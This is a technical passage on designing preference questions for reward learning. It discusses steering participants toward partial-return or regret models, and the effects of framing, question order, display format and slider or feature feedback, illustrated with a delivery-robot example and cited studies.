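A designer can also try to get people to judge in the way a preference model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested three ways of doing this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a program learns a reward from people's judgements and then a policy from the reward. The researchers used the same van task, with segments of up to three moves, and taught all participants the rewards beforehand. Each experiment had a control group and two groups that the researchers steered towards different models.

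In the first intervention, one group saw each segment's partial return, labelled as a score. Another group saw each segment's regret, labelled as an "opportunity cost", along with the best possible scores used to calculate it. Nobody told participants to use these numbers. A robot still learning the reward couldn't display them, because calculating them requires knowing the reward, so the intervention only tested whether people can be influenced at all.

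The second intervention trained participants to compute either the "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score" (the score so far plus the best score still obtainable). They practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on 12, and then judged 50 pairs without feedback. The question also changed to ask which path had the higher value of the quantity they had learned, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training from that of the new question. In a follow-up, participants trained on the van task but then judged a spaceship task with different rewards.

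The third intervention changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", the partial-return group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group "Which path reflects better decision-making?" A follow-up added tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random. Regret and the change in expected return differ when chance is involved, so the follow-up had a group for each, and the group for the change in expected return read "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

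The table gives the share of answers that matched the target model's better option. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the control group (p < 0.05). The last column shows whether rewards learned from the steered group's answers led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from the control group's.

| Intervention | Target model | People (steered/control) | Match, control | Match, steered | Learned reward |
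|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities displayed | partial return | 39/42 | 48.6% | 75.3%* | better |
| | regret | 43/42 | 55.9% | 75.8%* | better |
| Training | partial return | 10/10 | 53.7% | 75.5%* | worse |
| | regret | 10/10 | 68.8% | 75.4%* | better |
| Training, then new task | partial return | 10/10 | 60.0% | 86.3%* | better |
| | regret | 10/10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | better |
| Question | partial return | 9/9 | 54.8% | 65.2%* | better |
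| | regret | 9/9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | better |
| Question, with tunnels | change in expected return | 10/10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | better |
| | regret | 10/10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | mixed |

In all four experiments without tunnels, the control groups, which were not steered, matched regret more often than partial return, by 7 to 15 percentage points. This supports the 2022 result that people tend to think ahead by default. It also helps explain why steering towards partial return had larger effects, since there was more room for change.

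Showing people the quantities and training people to use them both worked well on the original task, but the regret training didn't carry over to the spaceship task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue was the reason. On seven-point scales, the regret group found it harder to stay focused than the partial-return group (2.4 against 1.2, where 7 is very difficult) and felt less able to determine the quantity they had learned (4.6 against 6.0).

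Changing the question is much easier, but it produced a clear shift only towards partial return. With the tunnels, the question meant to favour the change in expected return significantly improved the fit of the regret model instead. The researchers chose the wordings for the main experiment by voting among themselves, and better ones may exist.

Training people to use partial return made their answers fit the model, but the rewards learned from those answers led to worse driving. The likely reason is the offset problem described earlier, since comparisons between segments of equal length can't show whether the van should finish quickly. When the researchers added 50 artificial answers about pairs in which only one segment reached the destination, rewards learned with the partial-return model led to near-optimal driving more often. Getting people's answers to match the model may therefore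 not be enough to recover the reward.

The spaceship result for regret is also puzzling. The learned reward improved although the answers fitted the model no better than the control group's, so something else must have caused the improvement, perhaps chance. The researchers compared the learned rewards by inspecting curves, without significance tests, so small differences in the last column deserve little weight.

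The samples are another weakness. Each training group's 500 answers came from ten people, and the significance tests used answers rather than people as the units. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 participants from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment for poor comprehension or attention. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training. The large effects of displaying the quantities and of training people to use partial return probably hold despite these problems, but the smaller effects may not.

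### One action or a whole delivery?

A designer can avoid much of the ambiguity by showing what happens after the action. If two trajectories start in the same state, involve no chance and continue until the task ends, the partial-return and regret models give identical predictions. The user then has no later events to imagine, so it doesn't matter whether they look ahead.

In the example, the robot would ask about two complete deliveries, one that arrives five minutes late and one that arrives on time after crossing a crowd. The user chooses the crowd, and the robot correctly infers c < 5, a looser bound than the false c < 1. The robot can then tighten the bound by asking about other complete deliveries, such as one that arrives three minutes late.

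A question about a single action leaves the user to predict what follows, and their prediction may differ from the robot's. Suppose the user thinks that missing the lift adds only one more minute. Waiting then has a total penalty of 2, so they prefer it to crossing. If the robot correctly assumes that the user is thinking ahead, but uses its own forecast of four more minutes, it infers c > 5 and wrongly attributes the choice to a dislike of crowds instead of a belief about the lift. Describing the complete delivery removes this error too, because the user and the robot then evaluate the same consequences.

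Complete trajectories take longer to watch, and a five-minute delivery might include dozens of turns that don't affect the reward. Regan and Boutilier's event summaries solve this problem for an additive reward, because only the feature totals matter. A single trip through the quiet corridor shows the door either open or locked, so the user may judge the robot's luck instead of its choice. Regan and Boutilier suggest that summaries could give the expected number of events under a policy, although "three minutes late on average" is harder to picture than one particular trip.

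Asking about a single action is still useful if the designer wants to learn the immediate reward and can hold the future constant. For example, the designer could ask, "Suppose the parcel arrives at the same time either way. Would you rather the robot crossed a crowd or interrupted someone?" This question is short and has no hidden consequences, but it works only if the comparison makes sense and the user accepts the supposition. For most questions about a robot's route, summarizing the complete delivery seems safer.

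### Correcting the answer or imposing a view?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they try to change only how a person uses their reward function to answer, not the reward function itself. In their experiments the reward was a price list that participants had just learned, so there was a correct answer to preserve. A delivery robot's users have their own preferences, which may be vague, and the experiments can't show whether training would change those preferences.

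Telling users which period to judge seems harmless, because the question "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" doesn't suggest that crowds are bad or that punctuality matters. It gives users information they need to answer, much as a question about speed should specify the unit. The robot can then interpret the answer correctly, and its planner can add up the consequences.

Practice with feedback is a stronger intervention, because the designer marks some answers as wrong. Participants' ratings suggest that it matters which model they are taught. They rated their agreement with the rule they had learned on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 in the partial-return group, which learned that the better path is always the one with the higher score so far, and 6.3 in the group that learned to use the biggest possible final score. The partial-return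 group still followed its rule in about three quarters of its answers. The program can treat those answers as reports about parts of a trip, but it would be wrong to present them as evidence of what these people want the robot to do.

Training people to use regret fits their own view better, but it could teach them to ignore what they know. The "biggest possible final score" used to calculate regret comes from the designer's model of what can happen next, and a user who knows that the lift often breaks down may have good reason to reject that score. In a fair test, people would keep their own preferences and choose between two robots, one using a reward learned from steered answers and the other using a reward learned from unsteered answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead measured performance against the reward they had taught participants.

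They also suggest using steering to collect answers of both kinds and telling the program which is which, so that the designer doesn't have to decide which reading is right. In their lottery example, partial return shows that winning is better than losing, and regret shows that buying the ticket was a bad decision. The delivery robot could likewise ask which action is worse in itself and, separately, which one it should take. The user would answer that crossing is worse and that the robot should cross. Although these answers seem to contradict each other, the first shows that c is above 1 and the second that it is below 5.

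## How do wording, order and display change the answer?

When asking a user to compare two scenarios, the designer chooses the wording, which scenario comes first, what the robot explains, and whether the user reads a sentence or watches the robot move. In the logistic model, these choices have no effect, because the probability of an answer depends only on the difference in reward between the two scenarios. If they do influence people's answers, the learned weights will include that influence as if it were a preference.

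The earlier question compared a delivery that goes through a crowd and arrives three minutes late with one that interrupts someone and arrives one minute late. For the user with p = 5 and c = 2.5, the crowd delivery's reward is 0.5 higher, so with β = 1 they pick it 62.2% of the time.

### Choosing between options and setting a number

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that wording can steer people towards immediate outcomes. Changing the task from choosing to setting a number can even reverse a preference. In the classic demonstration, a study of human judgement that didn't involve robots, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two road safety programmes (*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, 1988). One would reduce yearly casualties to 500 and cost $55 million, and the other would reduce them to 570 and cost $12 million. When people were asked to choose, 67% picked the more expensive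 programme, which would save more lives.

Other participants saw the same programmes with one of the four numbers missing, and filled it in to make the two programmes equally good. If someone decides that the safer programme would match the cheaper one at a cost of $40 million, they should choose the cheaper programme when the safer one costs $55 million. Only 4% of answers to this matching task implied a preference for the safer programme.

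The two kinds of answer imply different weights on casualties relative to cost. The safer programme costs $43 million more and prevents 70 more casualties, or about $614,000 per casualty. Most people who chose between the programmes acted as if preventing a casualty was worth more than that, while nearly everyone who filled in a number acted as if it was worth less.

Tversky and colleagues explained this by the prominence of the attributes. People who have to choose look for a reason, and "it saves more lives" is a good one because lives matter more than money. That reason isn't enough when they have to fill in a number, so they have to weigh lives against money. The more important attribute therefore counts for more in choices than in matching.

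The delivery robot could run into the same problem. A user might choose a seven-minute delay over an interruption, which implies p > 7, and then say that an interruption is as bad as a five-minute delay, which implies p = 5. Neither answer is a careless mistake, so asking again won't resolve the conflict. The problem also affects the lottery questions described earlier. Adjusting a probability until the user is indifferent between the options is a matching task, while the yes-or-no version is a choice, and the two may give different weights. A program that pools both kinds of answer would treat a systematic difference as random error. Choices seem the more natural evidence for a robot that chooses between deliveries, though they may exaggerate the weight of whichever feature is easiest to defend.

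### Gains and losses

Framing is a change of description that leaves the outcomes the same. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. A second group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die. The outcomes were the same, but only 22% took the certain option.

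People tend to avoid risk when options are described as gains and to accept it when they are described as losses. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment with 36 samples of participants and found the effect again, at about half its original size.

For the robot, this is a problem mainly in questions that involve a gamble. In the earlier example, the program offered a choice between a certain interruption and a coin toss between a perfect delivery and one that arrives twelve minutes late. If the wording stresses minutes saved, the user may avoid the coin toss, and the program infers that p is below 6. If the wording stresses minutes lost, the same user may take the coin toss, and the program infers that p is above 6. This effect can't arise in a question about two certain deliveries, but wording could still change the answer in other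 ways, for example if "arrives three minutes late" sounds worse than "arrives at 10:03".

### Which scenario comes first

The clearest evidence on order comes from elections. Ohio rotates the order of names on its ballots from precinct to precinct, which amounts to a large natural experiment. *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes* (Miller and Krosnick, 1998) found that order made a difference in about half of 118 races. It nearly always favoured the candidate listed first, by an average of 2.5 percentage points.

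We can add such an effect to the logistic model as a constant tilt b towards the first scenario:

P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(gap + b)))

Here the gap is the reward of the first scenario minus that of the second, and β is 1. In an evenly matched race between two candidates, the Ohio effect corresponds to a b of about 0.05. A user who watches two videos in a row and has forgotten some of the first by the end of the second could have a much larger tilt in either direction. Suppose b is 0.5. The table shows how often the user picks the crowd delivery, which is the better one, and what a program infers if it doesn't account for the tilt. The inferences assume that the program already has the correct value of c and enough answers to measure the percentages exactly.

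| Order | Picks the better delivery | Inferred gap | Inferred p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse delivery always first | 50.0% | 0 | 4.5 |
| Better delivery always first | 73.1% | 1 | 5.5 |
| Random order | 61.6% | 0.47 | 4.97 |
| No tilt | 62.2% | 0.5 | 5 |

If the worse delivery always comes first, the tilt cancels the gap and the answers make the two deliveries look equally good. A programmer could easily cause this by accident, for example by always putting the delivery with the interruption on the left because interruptions come first in the program's list of features. The tilt then favours the delivery with the interruption in every question, so the estimate of p settles at 4.5, and further answers make the program more certain of that wrong value.

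The harm is small in this case, because the robot would wrongly interrupt someone only to avoid a delay of between 4.5 and 5 minutes, and would lose at most 0.5 each time. With b = 2, though, the estimate would be 3, and the robot would interrupt people to save them a little over three minutes.

Random order removes most of the error when the tilt is small, because the two orders push the estimate in opposite directions. The errors don't quite cancel because the logistic curve is not a straight line, so the average is 61.6% instead of 62.2%. With a strong tilt (b = 2), the user picks the better delivery only 55% of the time even in random order. The inferred gap then shrinks from 0.5 to 0.21, which makes the user seem much less consistent than they are.

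A better solution is to randomise the order and also estimate b. In the example, the log-odds of picking the first scenario are 1 when the better delivery comes first (the gap plus b) and 0 when it comes second (b minus the gap). Half the sum of these log-odds is b, and half their difference is the gap, so the program recovers 0.5 for both. If the order never varies, the program has only one of these equations and can't separate the gap from b.

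### Context and the robot's own guess

A robot can also explain the situation before it asks. Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso (2009), in *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses*, studied how the content of a robot's question affects whether people answer correctly. They studied this because a robot that is unsure of something can ask whoever is nearby, but that person may not understand the robot's situation or even the question.

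The same three researchers later tested four kinds of information that a robot could include in its questions: the context around the robot, its own guess at the answer, its uncertainty, and feedback about the sensors behind the guess. In the first experiment, people built things out of blocks with a toy robot, which asked them about the shapes. In the second, a real mobile robot asked people where it was. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot in both experiments, a method known as Wizard of Oz.

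The same combination of information gave the most accurate answers in both experiments, although the robots and tasks were very different. It also gave more accurate answers than the combination that a group of experts in human–robot interaction had predicted would be best. Intuition may therefore be a poor guide to choosing a question format, even for designers who know the field well.

All these questions had correct answers, such as a block's shape or the robot's location, so the researchers could count mistakes. In related work that came closer to personal judgement, *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data*, Rosenthal and Dey (2010) asked participants to sort a stranger's emails into folders and to judge how interruptible strangers were while working. They scored these answers against what the strangers had reported about themselves. With the delivery robot's questions,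 the user's own reports would be the standard, so there is nobody else to check the answers against.

The finding about context probably carries over to preferences. If the user doesn't know that the parcel is urgent, or that the crowd is a queue for lunch, they will evaluate a different delivery from the one the robot is asking about. But the designer needs to give the same context for both scenarios. A remark such as "the person in this office is on the phone" makes one interruption seem worse, and if the phone call isn't among the features, its effect goes into p.

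Offering the robot's own guess is riskier. A guess can help with a factual question because it gives the person something to check and is often right. But if the question is about a preference, the user may accept the guess out of politeness or indifference, and no fact would expose the error.

Suppose the robot's current estimate of p is 4, so it predicts that the user will prefer the delivery with the interruption and says so before asking. If this tilts the answer by 0.5, the user picks each delivery half the time, and the program infers that p is 4.5 instead of 5, which is closer to its earlier estimate. Randomizing the order doesn't help, because the guess favours the same delivery wherever it appears. The program can measure this effect by leaving out the guess in a random half of the questions, but the simplest solution is never to show it.

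A statement of uncertainty seems safer, since "I'm not sure how much you mind crowds" doesn't favour either scenario. But it does draw attention to crowds, which is why the explanations that Merker and colleagues tested had mixed effects.

People may be less suggestible when a robot asks the question. A news article, *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track*, describes an experiment by Bethel in which an interviewer mentioned objects that had not been in a scene and later asked witnesses about them. This misinformation reduced the accuracy of witnesses' recall by 40% when the interviewer was human, but had no effect when a small humanoid robot followed the same script. However, the experiment tested memory, and people may resist a false claim about something they saw more easily than a suggestion about what they like. A robot's guesses about preferences could therefore still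 bias the answers.

### Text, video and virtual reality

A sentence such as "one crowded corridor, three minutes late" mentions only the features in the model. A video also shows how fast the robot turns, how close it passes to people, and anything else in view. Video therefore gives the user a better idea of what the delivery would be like, but lets properties outside the model influence the answer. With text, users have to imagine the crowd themselves, and they may imagine different ones.

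*The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (De Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025) compared three visual displays, without a text condition. A simulated robot drove past boxes and a standing person to reach a goal. Participants saw this in a virtual-reality headset from the standing person's position, in an ordinary video from the same position, or in a video from above. In each question, they watched two trajectories with the same start and goal, one after the other and without replays, then picked the one they preferred.

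The 31 participants each answered the same 25 questions with all three displays, in random order, which gave 2,325 answers. About 81% ranked the headset first for usefulness, and 91% ranked it first as the display they intended to use. They also felt more confident in their judgements with the headset than with either video. The rankings for ease of use did not differ significantly.

Their answers often changed between displays:

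| Displays compared | Same answer | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| Headset and view from above | 69.2% | 9.6 points |
| Headset and first-person video | 68.6% | 11.8 points |
| The two videos | 67.0% | 14.2 points |

De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences change between interfaces and that designers should use one interface throughout. The advice is sensible, but the agreement rates don't show that the displays caused the changes. Participants never answered the same question twice in the same display, so we don't know how often they would have changed their answers even with the same display.

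Ordinary inconsistency could explain all of the disagreement. Suppose the display has no effect and each person picks their favourite trajectory with probability q every time. A person's two answers agree if they pick the favourite both times or the other trajectory both times, which has probability q² + (1 − q)². With q = 0.8, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 68%, almost exactly the observed rate. In the logistic model with β = 1, q = 0.8 corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39, so the participants needn't have been especially careless.

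The comparison between rows also gives little sign of a display effect. If immersion changed what people preferred, answers from the two videos should agree with each other more than either set agrees with answers from the headset, but they agreed slightly less. Chance could explain much of the variation between people. With 25 questions per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 points, close to the figure for the headset and the view from above.

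When people answered differently on video and in the headset, the trajectories they preferred on video tended to be shorter and straighter, and sometimes brought the robot closer to the person. This suggests that the display affected their answers, because random errors should not favour one direction. A robot passing close by is also plausibly more unpleasant in a headset than on a screen. But De Heuvel and colleagues chose not to test these differences for significance, because they had not controlled how the two trajectories in a question differed.

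The researchers then trained a robot on the answers from each display. In 1,000 simulated runs, the robot trained on headset answers kept an average minimum distance of 1.33 metres from the person. The distance was 1.20 metres for the view from above, 1.28 metres for the first-person video and 1.25 metres for a robot trained without any preferences. The first-person robot also took paths of 5.4 metres, compared with 4.9 metres for the others. The differences for the headset and the view from above were in the expected direction, but the paper reports only one trained robot per display, and training the same robot twice can also give different results.

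If the effect is real, a designer who learns an additive reward from videos shot from above will get too small a weight for distance to people. The robot would then pass closer to people than they like in person.

### Repeating an answer

The agreement rate of about 68% also limits how accurately any response model can predict answers. If q is 0.8 for every question, even a program that knows each person's favourite can predict only 80% of the answers. But answers would also agree 68% of the time if people were certain about 36% of the questions and answered the other 64% at random. In that case the certain answers are reliable, and the designer should look for more questions like them. To distinguish the two cases, the designer has to repeat individual questions several times.

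Repeated answers can also agree for reasons other than a stable preference. A user who always clicks on the first scenario will give the same answer every time if the order stays the same, and the program will learn nothing about the weights. The designer should therefore swap the two scenarios in some repeats. The repeats should also come after many other questions, when the user is less likely to remember the earlier answer.

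### How many features differ, and how familiar they are

The scenarios in this section's first question differ in all three features, which makes it harder than a question about only an interruption and a delay. Difficulty can make an answer more random or push it in a particular direction.

Perrault and Boutilier (2019), in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, model the randomness in users' answers. Their program controls the temperature of a house and asks the user to compare the comfort of two states. They assume that comparisons are harder if the states differ in more ways, and easier if the states resemble the present or the recent past. For example, it should be easier to compare two summer states in summer than in winter. They point out that prospective home buyers visit ten homes on average, and that 80% know whether a home is right as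 soon as they step inside.

In their model, the user's estimate of the difference in reward has a random error with the standard deviation

σ = 0.05 + 0.05 × (D + E)

D is the distance between the two states, calculated by adding their differences in every feature. E is their combined distance from the closest state the user has experienced, and it grows by 1% for every hour since that experience.

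In the question about the two deliveries, D is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. If the robot has just made the crowd delivery, E is 0 + 4 = 4 and σ is 0.45, so a user who picks whichever delivery seems better will be right 87% of the time. If that delivery was a week ago and nothing closer has happened since, E rises to 21.3 and σ to 1.31, and the user will be right only 65% of the time. On these assumptions, a robot learning about crowds should ask soon after it has driven through one.

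While a robot waits for a good moment to ask, it must act on what it has learned so far. Perrault and Boutilier's program therefore weighs the expected value of each question against its cost. That cost depends on distance and recency in much the same way as the error does. In simulations of 1,000 hours with real weather data, the program asked an average of 180 questions, and its total reward after costs was $892. A program that asked every hour learned a slightly better policy but paid $348 for its questions instead of $58, and its total was $664. In a second simulation, the season changed from winter to summer and back. The selective program asked more questions when summer came but not when winter returned, because it had already learned enough about winter.

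Simulated users gave all the answers, so these results don't test the assumptions about people. The distance D is a crude measure of difficulty. Two deliveries that differ only by four minutes have the same D as the two in the example, although the comparison is surely easier. D also depends on the unit of time, and would be 122 in the example if the program measured lateness in seconds. In the model, errors are equally likely to go in either direction. But a user who has just squeezed past the robot in a crowd might have a clearer opinion of crowds, or might be unusually annoyed with them.

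Even random errors can lead to wrong weights if questions about some features are harder than questions about others. Suppose crowds are hard to judge from a description, so that β is only 0.5 in questions about them. The user then picks a one-minute delay over a crowded corridor 68% of the time, instead of 82%. A program that assumes β = 1 everywhere infers a reward gap of 0.75 instead of 1.5, and a crowd penalty of 1.75 instead of 2.5, so the robot will drive through crowds too readily.

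A more complicated question may also push answers in one direction. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues) builds on a cognitive science theory in which people have a rough sense of how good each option is overall and also compare the options on each feature. They sometimes get these comparisons wrong or treat a small difference as a tie. They combine the overall sense and the comparisons to estimate which option is best.

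In the example, the crowd delivery has the higher total but is better on only one of the three features, because it interrupts nobody. The other delivery is better on two, since it has no crowd and arrives earlier. A user who is unsure of the totals might be swayed by that count. The logistic model can't account for this because it uses only the totals.

The best-known context effects require a third option. De Peuter and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which 70% of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. Someone then adds a trip to London without coffee, which nobody should want. If 40% now choose London with coffee, the added option has made that trip more attractive. A question with only two scenarios avoids such decoys, which is a reason to prefer it to a longer list.

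Context can still matter with two options. One dataset that De Peuter and colleagues used contains judgements of which of two voting districts is more compact, with each district described by six geometric measures. The Bradley–Terry model had a total log loss of 3,432, where lower is better, and their model of human choice had 3,371. An earlier model, in which the weights shift with the average features of the options on display, had 3,305. Combining this earlier model with theirs gave the lowest loss, 3,276.

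The 4.5% improvement is statistically significant but modest, and it comes from judgements of shape, not preferences about what a robot should do. Still, it suggests that the weights people use can depend on what else is in the question. This is less of a risk if the designer keeps the questions short, with two or three features that differ.

### Testing a format by random assignment

A designer can test whether a format matters by assigning it to users at random. For example, half of the users could get written summaries of deliveries and the other half videos of the same deliveries. Both groups compare the same pairs, and the program randomises which delivery comes first. Because the formats are assigned at random, any difference between the groups' average weights beyond what chance would produce is due to the format.

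Small effects take many answers to detect. A tilt of 0.5 towards the first scenario makes it win about 62% of the time instead of 50%, and the designer needs about 145 independent answers for an 80% chance of a significant result. A difference in weights takes more answers to detect. Suppose the summaries lead users to answer as if p were 5 and the videos as if it were 5.5. When the alternative is a six-minute delay, 73% of users who see the summaries and 62% of those who see the videos pick the interruption. The designer would need about 290 users in each group if every user answered this question once. Asking the same person more questions helps less than asking more people, because one person's answers tend to be similar, so the analysis should treat the person, not the answer, as the unit.

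Within each group, some questions should be repeated later in the same format and others in the other format. If people repeat 75% of their answers when the format stays the same but only 68% when it changes, the seven-point difference measures how much the format change adds to ordinary inconsistency. The headset study lacked this comparison. With 31 people, one more block of 25 repeated questions would probably have been enough to detect a difference of eight or nine points.

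Such a test shows whether two formats give different weights, but not which weights are right. The format with the most consistent answers isn't necessarily the most accurate, because a strong tilt also makes answers consistent. Nor is the most popular format, as the headset shows. To find out which weights are better, the designer can use the two-robot comparison suggested earlier for steered answers, with one robot for each format. New users with similar preferences would each get one of the two at random, without knowing which, and report after a few weeks of real deliveries how often they wished it had done something else.

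## What is gained by asking for more than a choice?

A choice between two scenarios has only two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information. Suppose the delivery robot must locate p, which lies between 0 and 12, and c, which lies between 0 and 6, each within an interval half a unit wide. Identifying one of the 24 × 12 = 288 combinations takes 8.2 bits, so even a user who makes no mistakes has to make at least nine choices. If the user gets 10% of the choices wrong, each one carries at most 0.53 bits, and the robot needs about sixteen.

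The robot could ask for a more detailed answer than a choice. This section compares the possible kinds of answer using one question: is it better to interrupt someone and arrive on time, or to go through a crowd and arrive four minutes late? For the user with p = 5 and c = 2.5, the rewards are −5 and −6.5, so interrupting is better by 1.5. If the user only chooses an option, the robot learns that p < c + 4.

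### "About equal"

The smallest addition is a third answer for scenarios that seem equally good. Bıyık and colleagues model it with a minimum perceivable difference, written d here. If the gap is the reward of scenario A minus that of scenario B, then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(d − gap))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(d + gap))

and "About Equal" gets the remaining probability. With d = 0, nothing remains and the formulas reduce to the ordinary logistic model.

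In the example, a user who can't answer "About Equal" picks the worse delivery 18% of the time. With that third answer available and d = 1, they pick the better delivery 62% of the time, the worse one 8% of the time, and "About Equal" the other 30%. Adding the third answer therefore removes more than half of the wrong picks.

For a user who makes no errors, "About Equal" means the gap is at most d in either direction. The possible weights then lie in a band between two parallel lines, here c + 3 ≤ p ≤ c + 5. That band covers 17% of the initial combinations, while the plain choice leaves 58%. Even a user who picks the interruption now reveals slightly more, because the gap must exceed 1, so p < c + 3.

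The band is only as reliable as the assumed d. If this user can't perceive differences below 2, they will answer "About Equal". A robot that assumes d = 1 will then conclude that p is at least c + 3, or 5.5 if it already knows c. The robot will make the same mistake if the user presses "About Equal" because they can't imagine the crowd or want to finish quickly. A designer can reduce this problem with a separate "I don't know" button that leaves the weights unchanged.

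The model becomes more complicated if the robot shows three or more scenarios. As *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) points out, the user then has to specify which of them are hard to tell apart.

### A slider

With a slider, the user can also show how much better one scenario is. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, let the user set it anywhere from −1 (a strong preference for one trajectory) to 1 (a strong preference for the other). Zero means no preference. In their model, a user who makes no errors sets it to

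slider = gap / L

where L is the gap at which the user moves the slider all the way to one end. Larger gaps get the same answer. L is a fraction of the largest gap between any two trajectories the robot could show, and the fraction varies from user to user.

If L is 5, our user sets the slider to 0.3. The robot infers that c + 4 − p = 1.5, so p = c + 2.5. The possible weights now lie on a line instead of anywhere on one side of a line. A setting at the end of the slider gives only an inequality, but it is stricter than the one a choice gives, because the gap must be at least L.

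The robot doesn't know L, and a wrong guess leads to wrong weights. If it assumes L = 10, it interprets the same setting as a gap of 3 and infers p = c + 1. Wilde and colleagues therefore treat the user's fraction as another unknown and learn it together with the weights. Their method still assumes the user keeps one scale throughout. A user who hasn't seen the worst delivery can't know what the end of the slider should stand for, and may change the scale after seeing it.

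Real users are also imprecise, so the model adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the setting, then rounds the result to the slider's nearest step. With a step of 1, the only positions are −1, 0 and 1, which makes the slider a three-way choice with an "about equal" answer. In their user studies, Wilde and colleagues used steps of 0.1, which gives 21 positions, and set σ to 0.35 because that value best predicted the answers of three people in a pilot study.

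With this much noise, a user whose true setting is 0.3 would end up on the wrong side of zero about 20% of the time before rounding. The slider's 21 positions could carry up to 4.4 bits, but an answer this noisy carries only about 0.9 bits if the robot knows L and initially considers every true setting equally likely. On the same assumptions, a three-way answer carries about 0.7 bits and a plain choice 0.55. The slider is still more informative, but by much less than you would expect from its number of positions.

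Wilde and colleagues first tested the slider on a simulated car with ten features, using 284 simulated users with σ = 0.1. After 20 questions chosen by information gain, the alignment between learned and true weights was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with three-way answers. They then ran two studies in which people taught a Fetch robot to serve a drink. Participants answered ten questions in each condition, then rated the trajectory that was best under the learned weights. They also answered ten more slider questions, which the researchers used to test the learned model's predictions.

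| Measure | Questions chosen | Slider | Three-way choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction score (higher is better) | at random (18 people) | −36.2 | −51.2 |
| | by information gain (14 people) | −28.8 | −46.0 |
| Rating of the trajectory (1–5) | at random | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| | by information gain | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Ease of answering (1–5) | first study | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| | second study | 3.6 | 4.6 |

Weights learned from the slider predicted the further answers significantly better than weights learned from choices, but the ratings of the trajectories did not differ significantly. Participants found the slider harder to use and did not find it more expressive. Wilde and colleagues suspect that ten questions of either type were enough to find a good trajectory in this task, so that better weights made no visible difference.

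The prediction scores are also less impressive than they look. Each is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to all ten answers together. If these are natural logarithms, a model that gave every slider position the same probability would score −30.4. By that baseline, weights learned from slider answers predicted about as well as a uniform guess or somewhat worse, and weights learned from three-way answers did much worse. The comparison favours the slider, but the noise model probably doesn't describe people well, as Wilde and colleagues suggest given the large σ.

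They also checked whether the slider had an unfair advantage from test questions that also used it. In the first study, the slider still did significantly better when the test mixed slider and three-way questions. This check matters because people often weigh features differently when they set a number than when they choose, as the road safety experiment showed.

### Which feature mattered most?

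Basu and colleagues keep the plain choice but follow it with a question about which feature was most responsible for the preference. A feature's contribution to the gap is its weight times the difference between the scenarios, wψ. The probability that the user names feature f is

P(f) = exp(β′ |w_f ψ_f|) / Σ exp(β′ |wᵢ ψᵢ|)

where the sum runs over all features and β′ describes how reliably the user identifies the largest contribution. The Bayesian update then uses both answers:

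p(w | choice, f) ∝ P(choice | w) P(f | w) p(w)

In the delivery question, the contributions are 5 for the interruption, 4 for lateness and 2.5 for the crowd. With β′ = 1, the user names them 69%, 25% and 6% of the time. If the user makes no errors and names the interruption, the robot learns that p is at least 4 and at least as large as c. Unlike a slider, this answer compares individual features instead of the totals.

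The table shows what the robot learns from this one question in each format, if the user makes no errors and L = 5 is known.

| Answer | What it implies | Combinations of p and c left |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the interruption | p < c + 4 | 58% |
| Picks it with "About Equal" available (d = 1) | p < c + 3 | 50% |
| Picks it and names the interruption as the main feature | p < c + 4, p ≥ 4 and p ≥ c | 22% |
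| Sets the slider to 0.3, in steps of 0.1 | c + 2.25 < p < c + 2.75 | 4% |

The slider's 4% depends most on there being no errors. With σ = 0.35, a range of one standard deviation on either side of the setting covers 29% of the combinations, and the true weights fall outside that range almost a third of the time.

The feature question has a different weakness. This user picked the delivery with the interruption, so the interruption counts against their choice. When asked for a reason, they may naturally give one in favour of the choice, such as "because it arrives on time". The robot would then wrongly conclude that lateness made the largest contribution and that p is at most 4. Basu and colleagues mention an alternative model that considers only features that favour the choice. Under that model, the same answer implies only that c is at most 4, which is correct. The wording of the question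 should match the model.

Asking for the user's reason is useful when several features favour the chosen scenario. When only one does, the robot can infer the reason from the choice alone. Suppose a user prefers a delivery that goes through a crowd and arrives three minutes late to one that interrupts someone and arrives one minute late. The chosen delivery is better only because it interrupts nobody, so the interruption must outweigh the crowd and the extra delay together, which means it contributed most to the choice.

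Basu and colleagues tested the method with ten people, who answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with the feature question, all about a simulated car. In ten new traffic situations, participants saw one trajectory from each learned reward. They chose the trajectory from the reward learned with feature questions 74% of the time, and also rated it higher for safety, efficiency and how well it matched what they wanted. But that reward was learned from 40 answers and the other from 20, so the study doesn't show which method makes better use of a person's time.

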